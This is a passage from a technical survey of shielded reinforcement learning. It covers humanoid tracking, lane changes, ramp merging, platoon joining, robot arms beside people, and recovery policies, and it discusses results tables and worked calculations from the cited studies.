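The plan went much worse on a humanoid. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) studied policies that make a robot's whole body follow a prescribed movement. They fine-tuned copies of one policy in different ways and ran them all with the same filter on in simulated scenes with obstacles.

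| Further training | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.75% |
| With the filter | 19.31% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.48% |
| With the filter and information about the nearest constraint | 5.01% |
| With the filter, penalties and information | 1.71% |

The policy in the first row had trained without the filter and kept pushing towards places the filter blocked. The filter's corrections also put the robot into postures that the policy hadn't learned to control. On a physical robot reaching past a basketball, operators had to stop five of ten trials because the robot thrashed violently, even though the filter was running. With the full method, they stopped none. Training with the filter on helped only a little by itself. Most of the improvement came from giving the policy information about where the constraint was and which actions would lead away from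 it.

A second policy gained less from the full method. Its time in violation fell from 20.45 to 11.27 per cent in simulation, and on the physical robot neither version needed an emergency stop. The full method also raised its tracking error on the robot from 5.45 to 12.17 centimetres. A team with an existing policy should therefore test it behind the shield before retraining it.

Gradually fading out the shield suits cases where it helped the robot get started but forbids too much, such as a shield that keeps a warehouse robot a metre from every shelf. If the robot scratches a shelf during the fade, the damage is minor. If it also works near people, the team can fade out the shelf rule and keep the rule about people permanently.

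### When the shield fails in use

A shield that stays on will still fail sometimes. Mohnot and colleagues list several causes in their system: the robot holds each command for a short time before the shield can act again, the model of the robot is inexact, and the shield relaxes its constraints when it can't satisfy all of them. Other shields fail because they don't look far enough ahead or finish their calculations too late, and a broken sensor can give any shield incorrect information about its surroundings.

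If the shield stops responding, a separate timer can brake the corridor robot after, say, 100 milliseconds without a decision. The timer and the brake shouldn't share a computer or power supply with the shield, or one fault could disable them all. A walking humanoid can't stop as simply, so it needs a fallback controller that can bring it to a stable stance.

It is worse if the shield approves an unsafe action, because nothing triggers the brake. Only a policy that has learned to avoid such actions can then prevent the violation. A penalty during training is therefore worthwhile even for a shield that stays on permanently, as the *CBF-RL* results without the filter suggest.

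The Snake figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable a shield must be to justify some dependence on it. If the shield is missing in a fraction q of games, the agent trained with the strict informed shield averages 97.50 − 37.22q, and the agent trained without a shield averages 95.97 − 17.84q. These are equal at q = 0.079, so the agent trained with the shield has the higher average if the shield is missing in less than about 8 per cent of games. This assumes that outages are random, but a robot's shield is more likely to fail in smoke, in glare or on an unfamiliar floor, where the policy will probably do badly too.

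## Shielded training for driving

A team training a robot can often clear the room or put up a barrier, but a car on a public road has to deal with drivers its designers can't control. Its shield therefore depends on assumptions about what those drivers might do. The car may crash if these assumptions are too optimistic, while overly cautious ones may keep it from ever crossing a junction.

### Legal safety

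Like the corridor robot's shield, a shield for driving can't rule out collisions that other people cause. It usually promises legal safety, which on the road means that the car doesn't cause a collision as long as other road users keep to the traffic rules. If L is the set of everything that other road users can physically do without breaking those rules, a legally safe shield guarantees that

no collision occurs at any time t, whichever behaviour in L the others choose.

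The fewer behaviors by other road users a shield allows for, the more freedom the car has. At a green light, a shield that assumes cross traffic will stop at red lets the car go. A shield that allows for any driver running the light must hold the car back while any vehicle approaches from the side, which on a busy road may be a very long time. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that if designers don't specify safety tightly enough, standing still may be the only action a shield can verify as safe at an urban intersection.

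Real drivers break rules. A designer can make the shield stop assuming that a driver will obey a rule once that driver has visibly broken it, for example by treating a speeding car as one that may keep speeding. This helps only if the self-driving car still has time to respond. Legal safety also doesn't cover collisions that are other drivers' fault, and a shield could make these more common. If its fallback is hard braking, the car might be hit from behind quite often without ever being at fault, so a team should count all collisions, not only those the car caused.

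Krasowski also explains why the check has to run while the car is driving. Proving in advance that a policy is safe would require working out every traffic situation that could occur and repeating the proof after every update, and a learning policy changes all the time. An online check needs to consider only the present situation.

### Set-based prediction

Some shields need little more than a braking distance. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which braking is the only permitted action when an obstacle is less than 5 metres away. Lane changes are harder to shield because the car also has to avoid traffic approaching from behind.

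Set-based prediction calculates every position that another road user could occupy at each future moment. If a car is at position x with speed v, and can brake at b and accelerate at a, then after t seconds it must be somewhere between

x + vt − ½bt² and x + vt + ½at²

unless it has already stopped or reached its top speed. This range is ½(a + b)t² long, plus the length of the car. For a car travelling at 25 metres per second, with b = 8 and a = 2, the range is 5 metres long after one second and 45 metres after three. Long predictions soon fill the whole road, so it makes sense to check only a short manoeuvre followed by a fallback, such as braking in lane. The shield permits the manoeuvre if the car's planned path never overlaps any of the ranges.

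Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second is about to move into the left lane, which takes three seconds, and another car is approaching from behind in that lane at 30. If the other driver keeps to a speed limit of 30, the car behind gains 15 metres during the lane change. Its driver then needs another 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 metres to slow down to 25, assuming a reaction time of one second and braking of 5 metres per second squared. The shield can permit the lane change if the initial gap is at least 22.5 metres.

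If the other driver might ignore the limit and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car behind gains 24 metres and ends up at 36 metres per second. Slowing down then takes 11 + 12.1 = 23.1 metres, so the gap must be at least 47.1 metres. Assuming the driver obeys the speed limit more than halves the gap the shield requires. In dense traffic, a car that waits for a 47-metre gap may stay in the right lane for the whole trip.

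Krasowski, Wang and Althoff applied this idea to reinforcement learning for lane changes in a 2020 paper, which Krasowski's dissertation reprints. Their shield works out which actions are safe given all the areas that other traffic could occupy. When the list of manoeuvres is short, a shield can test each one and let the learner choose among those that pass. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* that the 2020 method caused no collisions but achieved only 75 to 88 per cent of its lane-changing goals. Some of that shortfall is probably due to the shield allowing for everything other drivers could do.

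### Merging from a ramp

A car on a motorway entrance ramp can't wait long for a safe gap because its lane ends, whereas a car already on the motorway can stay in its lane. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, using highway-env, a simple open-source driving simulator. The car started 80 metres before a 70-metre merging zone and had to join traffic with initial speeds of 17 to 27 metres per second.

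Twice a second, the policy chose to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and a separate controller turned the choice into steering and acceleration. The shield simulated the chosen manoeuvre five steps ahead, assuming that the other cars would keep their present speed. If the simulation predicted a collision, or kept the car level with another one in the target lane, the shield made the car slow down instead. This takes much less computation than set-based prediction, but it covers only one future for each driver, so the shield can fail if someone speeds up to close the gap.

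Li and colleagues used a version of SAC with a cost budget, which they set according to the traffic density and the passenger's risk preference. They trained it in medium traffic for 500,000 steps with five random seeds, then tested it in 400 runs at each of three densities. Each cell below gives the results for dense, medium and light traffic.

| Training | Success | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
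| No budget or shield | 94.5%, 97.5%, 99.2% | 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.5% | 0.44, 0.25, 0.10 |
| Budget | 97.2%, 97.3%, 99.3% | 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.23, 0.13, 0.04 |
| Budget and shield | 98.3%, 98.8%, 98.9% | 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.3% | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Budget, shield and multi-step value estimates | 99.0%, 99.5%, 99.3% | 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |

Li and colleagues report 2 collisions in 400 runs for their full method in medium traffic. This is a rate of 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, as in their results tables, but at one point they give it as 0.05.

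The second and third rows differ only in whether the shield was used. With the shield, average cost fell sharply and success rose in dense and medium traffic, but collisions did not fall. The percentages correspond to about 5 collisions in 1,200 runs without the shield and 8 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The lower cost is also less impressive than it looks, because the shield blocks the same things that the cost function penalises, namely predicted collisions, driving alongside an occupied gap and pointless manoeuvres after merging. A run counts as a success only if its total cost stays below 0.5, so this overlap also explains part of the rise in success. Li and colleagues prove that the shield reduces expected cost, but they assume that the replacement action has a lower cost than the original one, both immediately and over the rest of the episode. Whether that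 is true depends on how well the shield predicts other drivers.

During training, the full method had the lowest crash rate of the four versions in the table. Li and colleagues don't give the total number of these crashes, but the shield presumably failed to prevent some of them, as it did in testing. The shield added little to merging time, since the four versions' averages were within a second of one another at each density.

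Plain PPO, a baseline with neither a budget nor a shield, matched the full method in dense traffic, with 99.5 per cent success and about one collision in 400 runs, but it crashed in 1.8 per cent of runs in medium traffic. Another baseline, a conventional planner without learning, merged 1.0 to 1.4 seconds faster than the full method but crashed in 1.0 to 2.7 per cent of runs.

### Connected cars changing lanes

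Other drivers are no longer unpredictable if every car on the road runs the same shield and shares its position with the others. Hegde and Bouroche (2025) tested this case in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, using an extended version of highway-env. All the cars learned together to merge from a ramp, and each ran its own shield.

The shield uses a control barrier function based on time headway, the time a car needs to cover the distance to the car in front. The margin is

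h = gap − (0.5 · v + buffer)

where v is the car's speed. At 28 metres per second, the headway of half a second amounts to 14 metres. The buffer is necessary because the required gap grows as the car speeds up. If a car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for one control step of a fifteenth of a second, the required gap grows by 10 centimetres, and without a buffer a permitted action could leave the car too close.

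Before a lane change, the shield applies the same rule to the nearest cars ahead and behind in the target lane. It repeats the check throughout the manoeuvre and steers the car back to its original lane if the gap becomes too small.

Hegde and Bouroche trained for 20,000 episodes with three random seeds and compared their method with a similar learner that had no shield. They then tested the best policies in 100 episodes.

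| Traffic | Training and test | Episodes to best policy | Average speed | Average number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 2 to 6 cars | With shield | 13,200 | 28.36 m/s | 0 |
| Light, 2 to 6 cars | Without shield | 19,800 | 27.70 m/s | 6.3 |
| Moderate, 4 to 8 cars | With shield | 16,200 | 26.54 m/s | 0 |
| Moderate, 4 to 8 cars | Without shield | 18,400 | 27.32 m/s | 5 |

In light traffic, the shielded learner earned higher rewards and found its best policy after 13,200 episodes, a third fewer than the 19,800 the unshielded learner needed. In moderate traffic, the reduction was only 12 per cent. With three seeds and an evaluation every 200 episodes, these counts depend partly on chance. The light-traffic comparison may also understate what the unshielded learner could do, because its best policy came almost at the end of training and it may still have been improving. At both traffic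 levels, rewards varied less between seeds with the shield.

The shield had little effect on speed. Shielded cars were 2.4 per cent faster in light traffic and 2.9 per cent slower in moderate traffic, where the rule about gaps matters more often. In test episodes held during training, shielded cars' headway never dropped below half a second in moderate traffic, while unshielded cars often came closer and sometimes crashed. Hegde and Bouroche didn't test the unshielded policy with a shield added, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from what the cars learned with the shield and how much from what the shield prevented during the test.

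They left out traffic with more than eight cars because it might not offer enough chances for a safe lane change, but this is the traffic in which a strict shield would be most likely to leave cars stuck on the ramp.

The zero crashes also depend on Hegde and Bouroche's assumption that cars share their positions without delay or lost messages. At 28 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second would use up 2.8 of the 14 metres. The two researchers leave traffic that includes human drivers to future work.

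### Joining a platoon

A platoon is a line of connected cars that drive close together at the same speed. Yin and colleagues trained a car to join one from an ordinary lane in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The inner lane of their motorway was reserved for platoons, and half the cars in the outer lane had simulated human drivers. Every half second, the joining car either changed lane or chose one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. It had to end up directly behind the last car of its chosen platoon.

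Their safety rule uses the time to collision:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Yin and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing it. In the first, they subtracted 100 points during training for a lane change that left less than two seconds to a collision, and 50 points for coming within one second of a collision in the outer lane. In the second, they replaced these penalties with a shield that blocked such actions. They appear to have put the shield around policies that had already finished training, so the experiment tests safety in use. At the start of training, two of the three algorithms, DQN and a variant called double DQN, collided in up to 10 per cent of attempts and succeeded in about 20 per cent.

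The shield was meant for the hardest conditions, with 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane. Each cell below gives the percentage of joining attempts that succeeded, followed by the percentage that the car abandoned because the shield blocked them.

| Algorithm | 500 vehicles an hour in the outer lane | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.7, 6.1 | 93.3, 6.5 | 92.8, 7.0 | 91.6, 8.3 |
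| Double DQN | 97.1, 2.8 | 96.3, 3.4 | 96.3, 3.6 | 95.5, 4.3 |
| PPO | 94.4, 5.2 | 96.1, 3.5 | 96.9, 2.8 | 96.8, 2.8 |

The collision rate was 0.0 per cent in every case except PPO in the heaviest traffic, where it was 0.1 per cent. In most of the remaining attempts, at most 0.4 per cent in any cell, the car merged in the wrong place or ran out of road. With the shield, the car abandoned nearly all the manoeuvres that would otherwise have ended in a collision. The shield also stopped some merges that would have succeeded with less than two seconds to spare.

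PPO trained with the penalties and tested without a shield succeeded in about 98 per cent of attempts and collided in fewer than 1 per cent. With the shield instead of the penalties, it succeeded in 94.4 per cent when the outer lane was quietest. In 10,000 attempts, the shield would therefore avoid at most 100 collisions, but there would be about 360 fewer successful joinings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of an abandoned joining are.

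Yin and colleagues reward a successful joining with 100 points and subtract 10,000 for a collision. Losing 360 joinings therefore lowers the total reward by 36,000 points, as much as 3.6 collisions would. By this measure, the shield is worth having if it prevents at least four collisions in 10,000 attempts. Their percentages are too coarse to check this exactly, since 0.0 per cent could mean four collisions. But if PPO without the shield collided in more than about 0.1 per cent of attempts, the shield is worth having.

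This sum counts an abandoned attempt to join a platoon only as a missed opportunity, which is reasonable because the car stays in the outer lane and can try another platoon. On an entrance ramp, abandoning the manoeuvre can mean stopping at the end of the lane beside fast traffic, so the same shield would have a much greater drawback there.

The other two algorithms, DQN and double DQN, showed no such trade-off. When trained with the penalties, they succeeded in fewer than 90 per cent of attempts in this heavy traffic, mostly because they joined in the wrong place or never finished. With the shield, they succeeded in 91.6 to 97.1 per cent. A penalty can discourage a learner from proceeding in situations where a shield would allow it.

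Time to collision is a weak basis for a shield, though. If two cars are 3 metres apart and travelling at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, so the shield does not intervene. If the front car then brakes hard, the car behind has almost no time to respond. A shield that used set-based prediction would not let the car get that close. This weakness may explain PPO's remaining 0.1 per cent collision rate, or ten collisions in 10,000 attempts.

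### When observations arrive late

A real car's sensors need time to detect an object, and its computer needs time to identify it, so the shield's observations are already out of date when it receives them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the 2017 type of shield to allow for such delays and tests the extended shields in CARLA, an open-source simulator with realistic vehicle physics, weather and sensors.

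Suppose observations arrive δ steps late. The shield has the state from δ steps ago and the commands it has sent since then, but it has no information about what anyone else has done in the meantime. Let R be the set of all states that the car could be in now. An action a is permissible only if

a is in A_safe(s) for every s in R

and the shield must also be sure of finding a safe action at the next step, again from old information. A longer delay gives other road users more time to do something unexpected, so R grows. Each extra state can rule out actions but can never make a forbidden action safe. The shield therefore permits less as the delay grows, and it intervenes earlier.

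For a stationary obstacle, an observation that is half a second old has the same effect as brakes that respond half a second late. At 15 metres per second, the shield has to brake 7.5 metres earlier. The delay has a larger effect when the obstacle is moving. A pedestrian who was 1 metre from the lane half a second ago, and can walk at 2 metres per second, might be in the lane by now, so the shield has to brake even though the pedestrian is most likely still on the pavement.

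A shield that ignores the delay would let the car continue in both cases, yet it would seem to work perfectly in a simulator that delivers observations instantly. Shortening the delay, for instance with a faster computer, can therefore make the car both safer and less hesitant, while loosening the shield's threshold only makes it less hesitant.

Cano Córdoba also studies shields for automated parking, with a probabilistic model of how a pedestrian moves through the car park, and compares them with automatic emergency braking. The tests of both kinds of shield use simulated vehicles.

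### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Another way to look further ahead is to judge whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* judges "options", which are short sequences of actions such as driving to the next intersection. An option's safety is the probability that every step in it is safe. The method learns these probabilities from experience, so it doesn't need a model of how the environment behaves. It uses them to make the policy less likely to choose the riskier options.

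Its tests used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time, with no steering or speed to control, so the task is closer to route-finding than to driving. It had to reach a goal, and at school time pedestrians blocked the shortest route. On a map of 43 by 43 cells, an agent with an ordinary one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. An agent that chose between options and used the new shield, which learned its probabilities during training, reached the goal and had 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent that also chose between options. Since that unshielded agent reached the goal too, the options explain the success in finding a route, and the shield explains the drop in violations.

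A smaller map is more relevant to cars because the agent had a 30 per cent chance of repeating its previous move at each step, which crudely imitates inertia. Both kinds of shielded agent reached the goal reliably, but shielding whole options led to 75 per cent fewer violations than shielding single actions. With probabilities learned before training, the reduction was 98 per cent, although collecting the data for them could itself cause violations on a real machine. The paper names CARLA as a natural next step, so the method has not yet been tested in realistic driving.

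### From simulators to real roads

The merging, lane-changing and platoon experiments all used simulators much simpler than a real road. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their vehicle model ignores forces, friction and inertia, which makes it unsuitable for precise control in highly dynamic conditions. CARLA is more realistic, but *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA, still lists safety guarantees and the transfer from simulation to real cars among the field's persistent problems.

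Simulated traffic also makes a shield based on legal safety look safer than it would be on real roads. In the merging and platoon studies, the simulated human drivers follow a standard formula that adjusts their speed to the car in front. They don't get distracted or deliberately speed up to close a gap. If every simulated driver obeys the rules that the shield relies on, a test can't show what happens when someone breaks them. A team could add drivers who speed, tailgate or run red lights, and report collisions with them separately.

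Krasowski tested two general-purpose methods for safe reinforcement learning on physical machines and found that they ran fast enough for real-time use. This doesn't show that a car can learn safely among human drivers. Krasowski writes that researchers still train and test learning agents for physical machines mainly in simulation, and argues that safe training in the real world would improve these agents.

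None of these driving studies trained a shielded car on a public road. Waymo relies heavily on simulation, and a developer with a good enough simulator has little reason to let a car explore on the road, even with a shield. Shielded learning on the road is easiest to justify for situations that simulators model poorly, such as how human drivers respond to a hesitant car. A trial would have to record the shield's interventions and all collisions while the policy was still changing, and it would have to cover a very large number of miles because collisions are rare.

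## Shielded training on robots

A shield for driving mostly has to predict what other people will do, but a shield for a robot depends more on what the robot can still do after the shield blocks an action. A robot arm can stop and stay where it is, but a drone that switches off its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step topples over. Many robots also have to touch things to do their job, so their shields can't forbid all contact.

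### What a robot can fall back on

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) requires every fallback to end in an "invariably safe state", where the machine can stay indefinitely. For arms and wheeled robots, this state is a complete standstill, in line with the safety standard for industrial robots.

Standing still isn't always safe, though. In one of the simulated tasks used by Thumm and his co-authors, a button becomes the wrong one to press as soon as the robot touches it, so a robot that stops there is already in violation. They left the buttons out of the shield for this reason. A physical arm could have a similar problem. If it has trapped someone's hand against a table, it keeps pressing if it holds its position, so its fallback has to release the hand.

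A drone with its motors off falls 1.2 metres in the first half second, so its fallback is to hover or land. Because hovering drains the battery, the shield's safe set must exclude states in which the drone has too little charge to land.

For a walking robot, the fallback depends on the floor. In the simplest model, a robot moving forward at speed v, with its centre of mass at height h, can come to rest in one step by putting its foot a distance of

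v · √(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, this is 30 centimetres. If there is a stair edge or someone's foot at that spot, the robot has to take more steps before it can stop, and the shield has to check that there is room for them.

The choice of fallback also affects performance. According to Krasowski and colleagues, drone researchers led by Fisac argued in 2019 that a shield does better in uncertain real conditions when it steers as far from danger as possible instead of making the smallest sufficient correction. A small correction leaves the machine at the edge of the safe set, where errors in the model matter most.

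When contact is part of the task, the designer can limit force or speed instead. If an arm with an effective mass m hits a springy surface of stiffness k at speed v, and its motors add nothing, the peak force is

F = v · √(k·m).

If the mass is 4 kilograms and the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second presses with 20 newtons, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second presses with 100 newtons. A shield with a limit of 50 newtons can therefore let the arm touch the surface at up to 0.25 metres per second. But the designer often doesn't know the stiffness in advance, especially if a part might jam.

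### An arm beside a person

Thumm and colleagues trained an arm with six joints to move its tip to a target while a person moved about next to it. The shield checks the arm more often than the policy chooses an action. Each action lasts for several short time steps, and at every step the shield does the following:

1. It plans one more step of the intended motion, followed by a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during each part of this plan, and all the space that the person could reach in the same time.
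3. If the two never overlap, the arm carries out the step.
4. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the stop that the shield verified one step earlier.

Because the arm starts at rest, it always has a verified stop available. Frequent checks also let the shield allow more actions. If it checked only once per action, it would have to block every action that the person might interrupt. With frequent checks, the arm can start moving and stop only if the person comes close.

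However, the arm may brake abruptly mid-movement and then need time to recover. Thumm and colleagues therefore added a second check at the start of each action, covering the whole action followed by a stop. They tried two ways of changing an action that fails this check. "Proactive replacement" draws random actions until one passes, and keeps the arm where it is if none does. "Proactive projection" moves the arm along the straight line towards its intended position, but only as far as the line stays clear. If the arm is already too close to the space the person could reach, it moves to the nearest point outside. The original shield keeps running underneath, so a badly chosen substitute action can make the motion less smooth but not unsafe.

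The arm was trained in simulation for 1 million steps with five random seeds, using PPO and recordings of human movement. Episodes lasted up to 400 steps.

| Method | Steps with an emergency stop | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shield only | 2.5%, and up to 7.5% early in training | Good performance |
| Shield and proactive replacement | About 0.25% | No loss |
| Shield and proactive projection | About 0.25% | Slight loss |
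| Shield and a budget for emergency stops | No suitable policy | Poor performance |

Over a full episode, the second check reduces emergency stops from about ten to one. The arm also moves more smoothly, which matters to the person beside it. But the count of stops leaves out the actions that the second check changed, which are also interventions. The policy may have proposed unsafe actions as often as before, so the reduction isn't evidence that it learned to avoid them.

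The policy's inputs were also limited to the direction and distance to its target and the distance from the arm's tip to the person's head. It could not detect an outstretched hand, so it could not learn to avoid one, and the shield alone had to protect the person's hands.

Thumm and colleagues report no safety violations with the shield. The results don't show how much the shield reduced performance, because they didn't train an unshielded arm for comparison in this study and they measured reward rather than the share of targets reached. The human movements were also recorded, so they didn't change in response to the arm as a real person's might, for example by leaning in to see why it had stopped.

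Whether projection or replacement works better depends on the task. In Safety Gym, with ten seeds and 2 million steps, projection greatly reduced emergency stops and only slightly reduced return. Replacement helped less, because often none of the randomly drawn actions passed the check. In the version with buttons, a penalty for emergency stops was hard to tune. A penalty of 0.01 per stop had no effect, while 0.1 made the agent avoid stops but perform worse on the task.

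Thumm and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, a Schunk LWA 4P. The shielded policy completed the task consistently, and the versions with a second check moved away from the person more smoothly. The evidence for this is a video, without counts. No training took place on the physical arm.

### A navigation shield that adjusts its caution

A mobile robot can stop as easily as an arm, but if it stops at every obstacle, it may never reach its destination. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) tried to solve this problem in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* by having a second learning agent adjust the shield while the robot drives.

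They started from an ordinary predictive filter, which forbids the robot to come within a fixed distance of any obstacle. With several obstacles around, such a filter often finds no permitted route at all. They replaced the prohibition with a cost. Leaving out a small term for smooth driving, their shield picks the action a′ that

minimises R · |a − a′|² + Σ ωᵢ / distanceᵢ

where a is the policy's proposal, R is the weight on following it, and ωᵢ is the weight on staying away from obstacle i. The shield considers four obstacles, the nearest in each quarter of the laser scanner's view.

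Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a wall and the policy outputs a move of 0.8 metres towards it. With R = 1 and a single prediction step, the shield limits the move to 0.73 metres if ω is 0.01, 0.55 metres if ω is 0.1, and 0.13 metres if ω is 1. A robot surrounded by obstacles often gets stuck if they all have the same weight, so the weights have to change with the situation.

The second agent, called the supervisor, sets R and the four obstacle weights. It loses a large number of points if the robot crashes or gets stuck. Otherwise its reward at each step is

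−(distance to the nearest obstacle) × (difference between proposed and executed action)².

The supervisor's penalty for a given correction is therefore ten times as large at 3 metres from an obstacle as at 30 centimetres. The supervisor learns to leave the policy's actions unchanged in open space and to intervene near obstacles. The task agent is rewarded only for approaching and reaching goals and isn't penalised for collisions.

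Dawood and his co-authors compared this shield with four baselines in simulation, training each for 1 million steps with three seeds. The easiest environment had five pillars, and the hardest had eight pillars and eight L-shaped walls.

| Method | Collisions in training | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without protection | Many | Most |
| SAC with a self-adjusting penalty | Fewer than plain SAC | Fewer than plain SAC |
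| SAC with a penalty that also responds to the rate of change | Fewer than plain SAC | Fewer than plain SAC |
| Predictive filter tuned by hand | None | Fewest in the two harder environments |
| Shield adjusted by the supervisor | Nearly none | More than with the fixed filter in the harder environments |

Some of the baselines had as many as 200 collisions. The adjustable shield had the highest ratio of goals to collisions in every environment, but this ratio favors it. Dawood and colleagues count zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero, so a method with 1,000 goals and no collisions scores 1,000, while one with 1,500 goals and a single collision scores 1,500. That ranking is reasonable for a small wheeled robot that can bump into a pillar without much harm. The fixed filter would be the better choice for a forklift, because the adjustable shield lacks the fixed filter's hard limit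 on distance and can accept slightly more risk to make progress.

When Dawood and colleagues gave the supervisor the goal's position and a reward for reaching it, the robot had more collisions than when the supervisor had no information about the task, but still fewer than with the self-adjusting penalties. The extra information gave the supervisor more to explore, and experimenting with the shield's settings causes crashes.

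Dawood and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, then tested them on a small physical robot, the wheeled ROSbot XL. As intended, the supervisor raised the weight of each obstacle as the robot approached it. They don't report how many goals the robot reached or how often it crashed. At five decisions a second, the simulated training would have taken about 56 hours of continuous driving on the real robot.

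### Learning when to hand over

Both of these shields contain a model of how the robot moves. There may be no usable model for a gripper that pushes objects, and its only input may be a camera image. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for such cases that learns from earlier violations when to intervene.

It uses two policies. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy, a learned fallback controller, only tries to reduce danger. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the danger of each action as

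q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the present state is a violation and 0 if not, and γ is a discount factor for risk. When the estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy takes over.

The discount factor determines how early recovery begins. On their physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. A violation that is certain to happen in five steps has a discounted risk of 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.0503, just enough to trigger recovery. At six steps the risk is 0.028, which is too low. If the violation has only a 50% chance of happening, an accurate critic triggers recovery three steps before it.

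The safety critic must be trained on examples of violations before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these examples beforehand by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where a gripper had to pull one block from among others, the method did much worse without this preparation. It worked well with 1,000 recorded steps but not with fewer.

Which actions the researchers recorded for training mattered just as much. The task policy learned from the actions it proposed, even when the recovery policy overrode them. When the researchers recorded the executed actions instead, the robot rarely succeeded, because the task policy never learned that its proposals led to a recovery.

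The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. It had to bring the tip of an instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles, using only an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, which used a self-adjusting penalty. The unprotected learner never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions.

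This comparison leaves out violations in the data used to train the safety critic, where 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. The penalty method received the same data, so comparing it with the safety critic is fair. The unprotected learner didn't need any of this data, so the break-even calculation should include these violations.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when violations happened. In the simulated block task, it was in control for more than 95 per cent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. They suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor in such cases. On the physical robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control for any of the violations. The critic had failed to detect the danger each time, so the robot wouldn't have called a supervisor.

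### Learning on a real arm in 2026

Researchers are still working on the handover. *SafeExplorer*, from July 2026, proposes a policy gradient (a rule for updating a policy) for learning with recovery interventions. Amin and colleagues instead relied on expert operators to step in. An operator can recognise a danger that no one has recorded before, but has to watch the robot constantly.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, kept the recovery policy and tried to fix the problem of missed dangers. Their safety critic estimates how risky an action is and also how much evidence it has for that estimate. For each action, the network produces four numbers, m, ν, α and β, and from these

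risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) and uncertainty = β / (ν · (α − 1)).

Here ν is the amount of evidence behind the risk estimate. On the physical arm, the recovery policy takes over if the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45. With m = −1, α = 3 and β = 1, the estimated risk is 0.27 whatever ν is. The uncertainty is 0.25 when ν is 2, so the arm carries out the action, but it rises to 1 when ν is 0.5, so the recovery policy takes over.

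The arm, a Franka Research 3, had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot on a motherboard. The task required touching the slot, so only excessive contact force and entering forbidden areas of the board counted as violations. Each method trained on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions, starting from 50 successful demonstrations. Shithil and Liu then tested each final policy in 50 trials.

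| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a standard system for learning on real robots | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery triggered by an ordinary risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI using risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Recovery based on risk alone caused about as many unsafe events as a plain penalty, and the final policy was no more successful. The large improvement came from stopping the arm when the critic had too little evidence. This fits the results on the surgical robot, where the critic's mistakes were the main problem.

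The improvement in success is harder to explain. Cautious shields usually restrict exploration, but here the most cautious method produced the best policy. Perhaps the arm spent less of its three hours jammed or pressing against the board. SEVI also stores the executed actions, and doing so had ruined learning in Recovery RL. SEVI's demonstrations may have prevented this, since they gave the policy examples of success to learn from.

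Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu say the method can't guarantee zero violations. The critic detected 82 per cent of unsafe attempts under familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent after they rearranged the cables and added distracting objects.

Building the shield also required failures. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed and 50 successful attempts to set the two thresholds, and further failures to train the critic. SEVI avoids 41 unsafe events per session compared with SERL, which is fewer in the first session than the 50 failures used for the thresholds alone. The shield is more worthwhile over several sessions, or if an operator can produce the failures gently.

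### Counts from physical robots

The table shows what each study reports about the four figures a team would most like to have.

| Study | Violations in training | Final success | Interventions | Hours of learning on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
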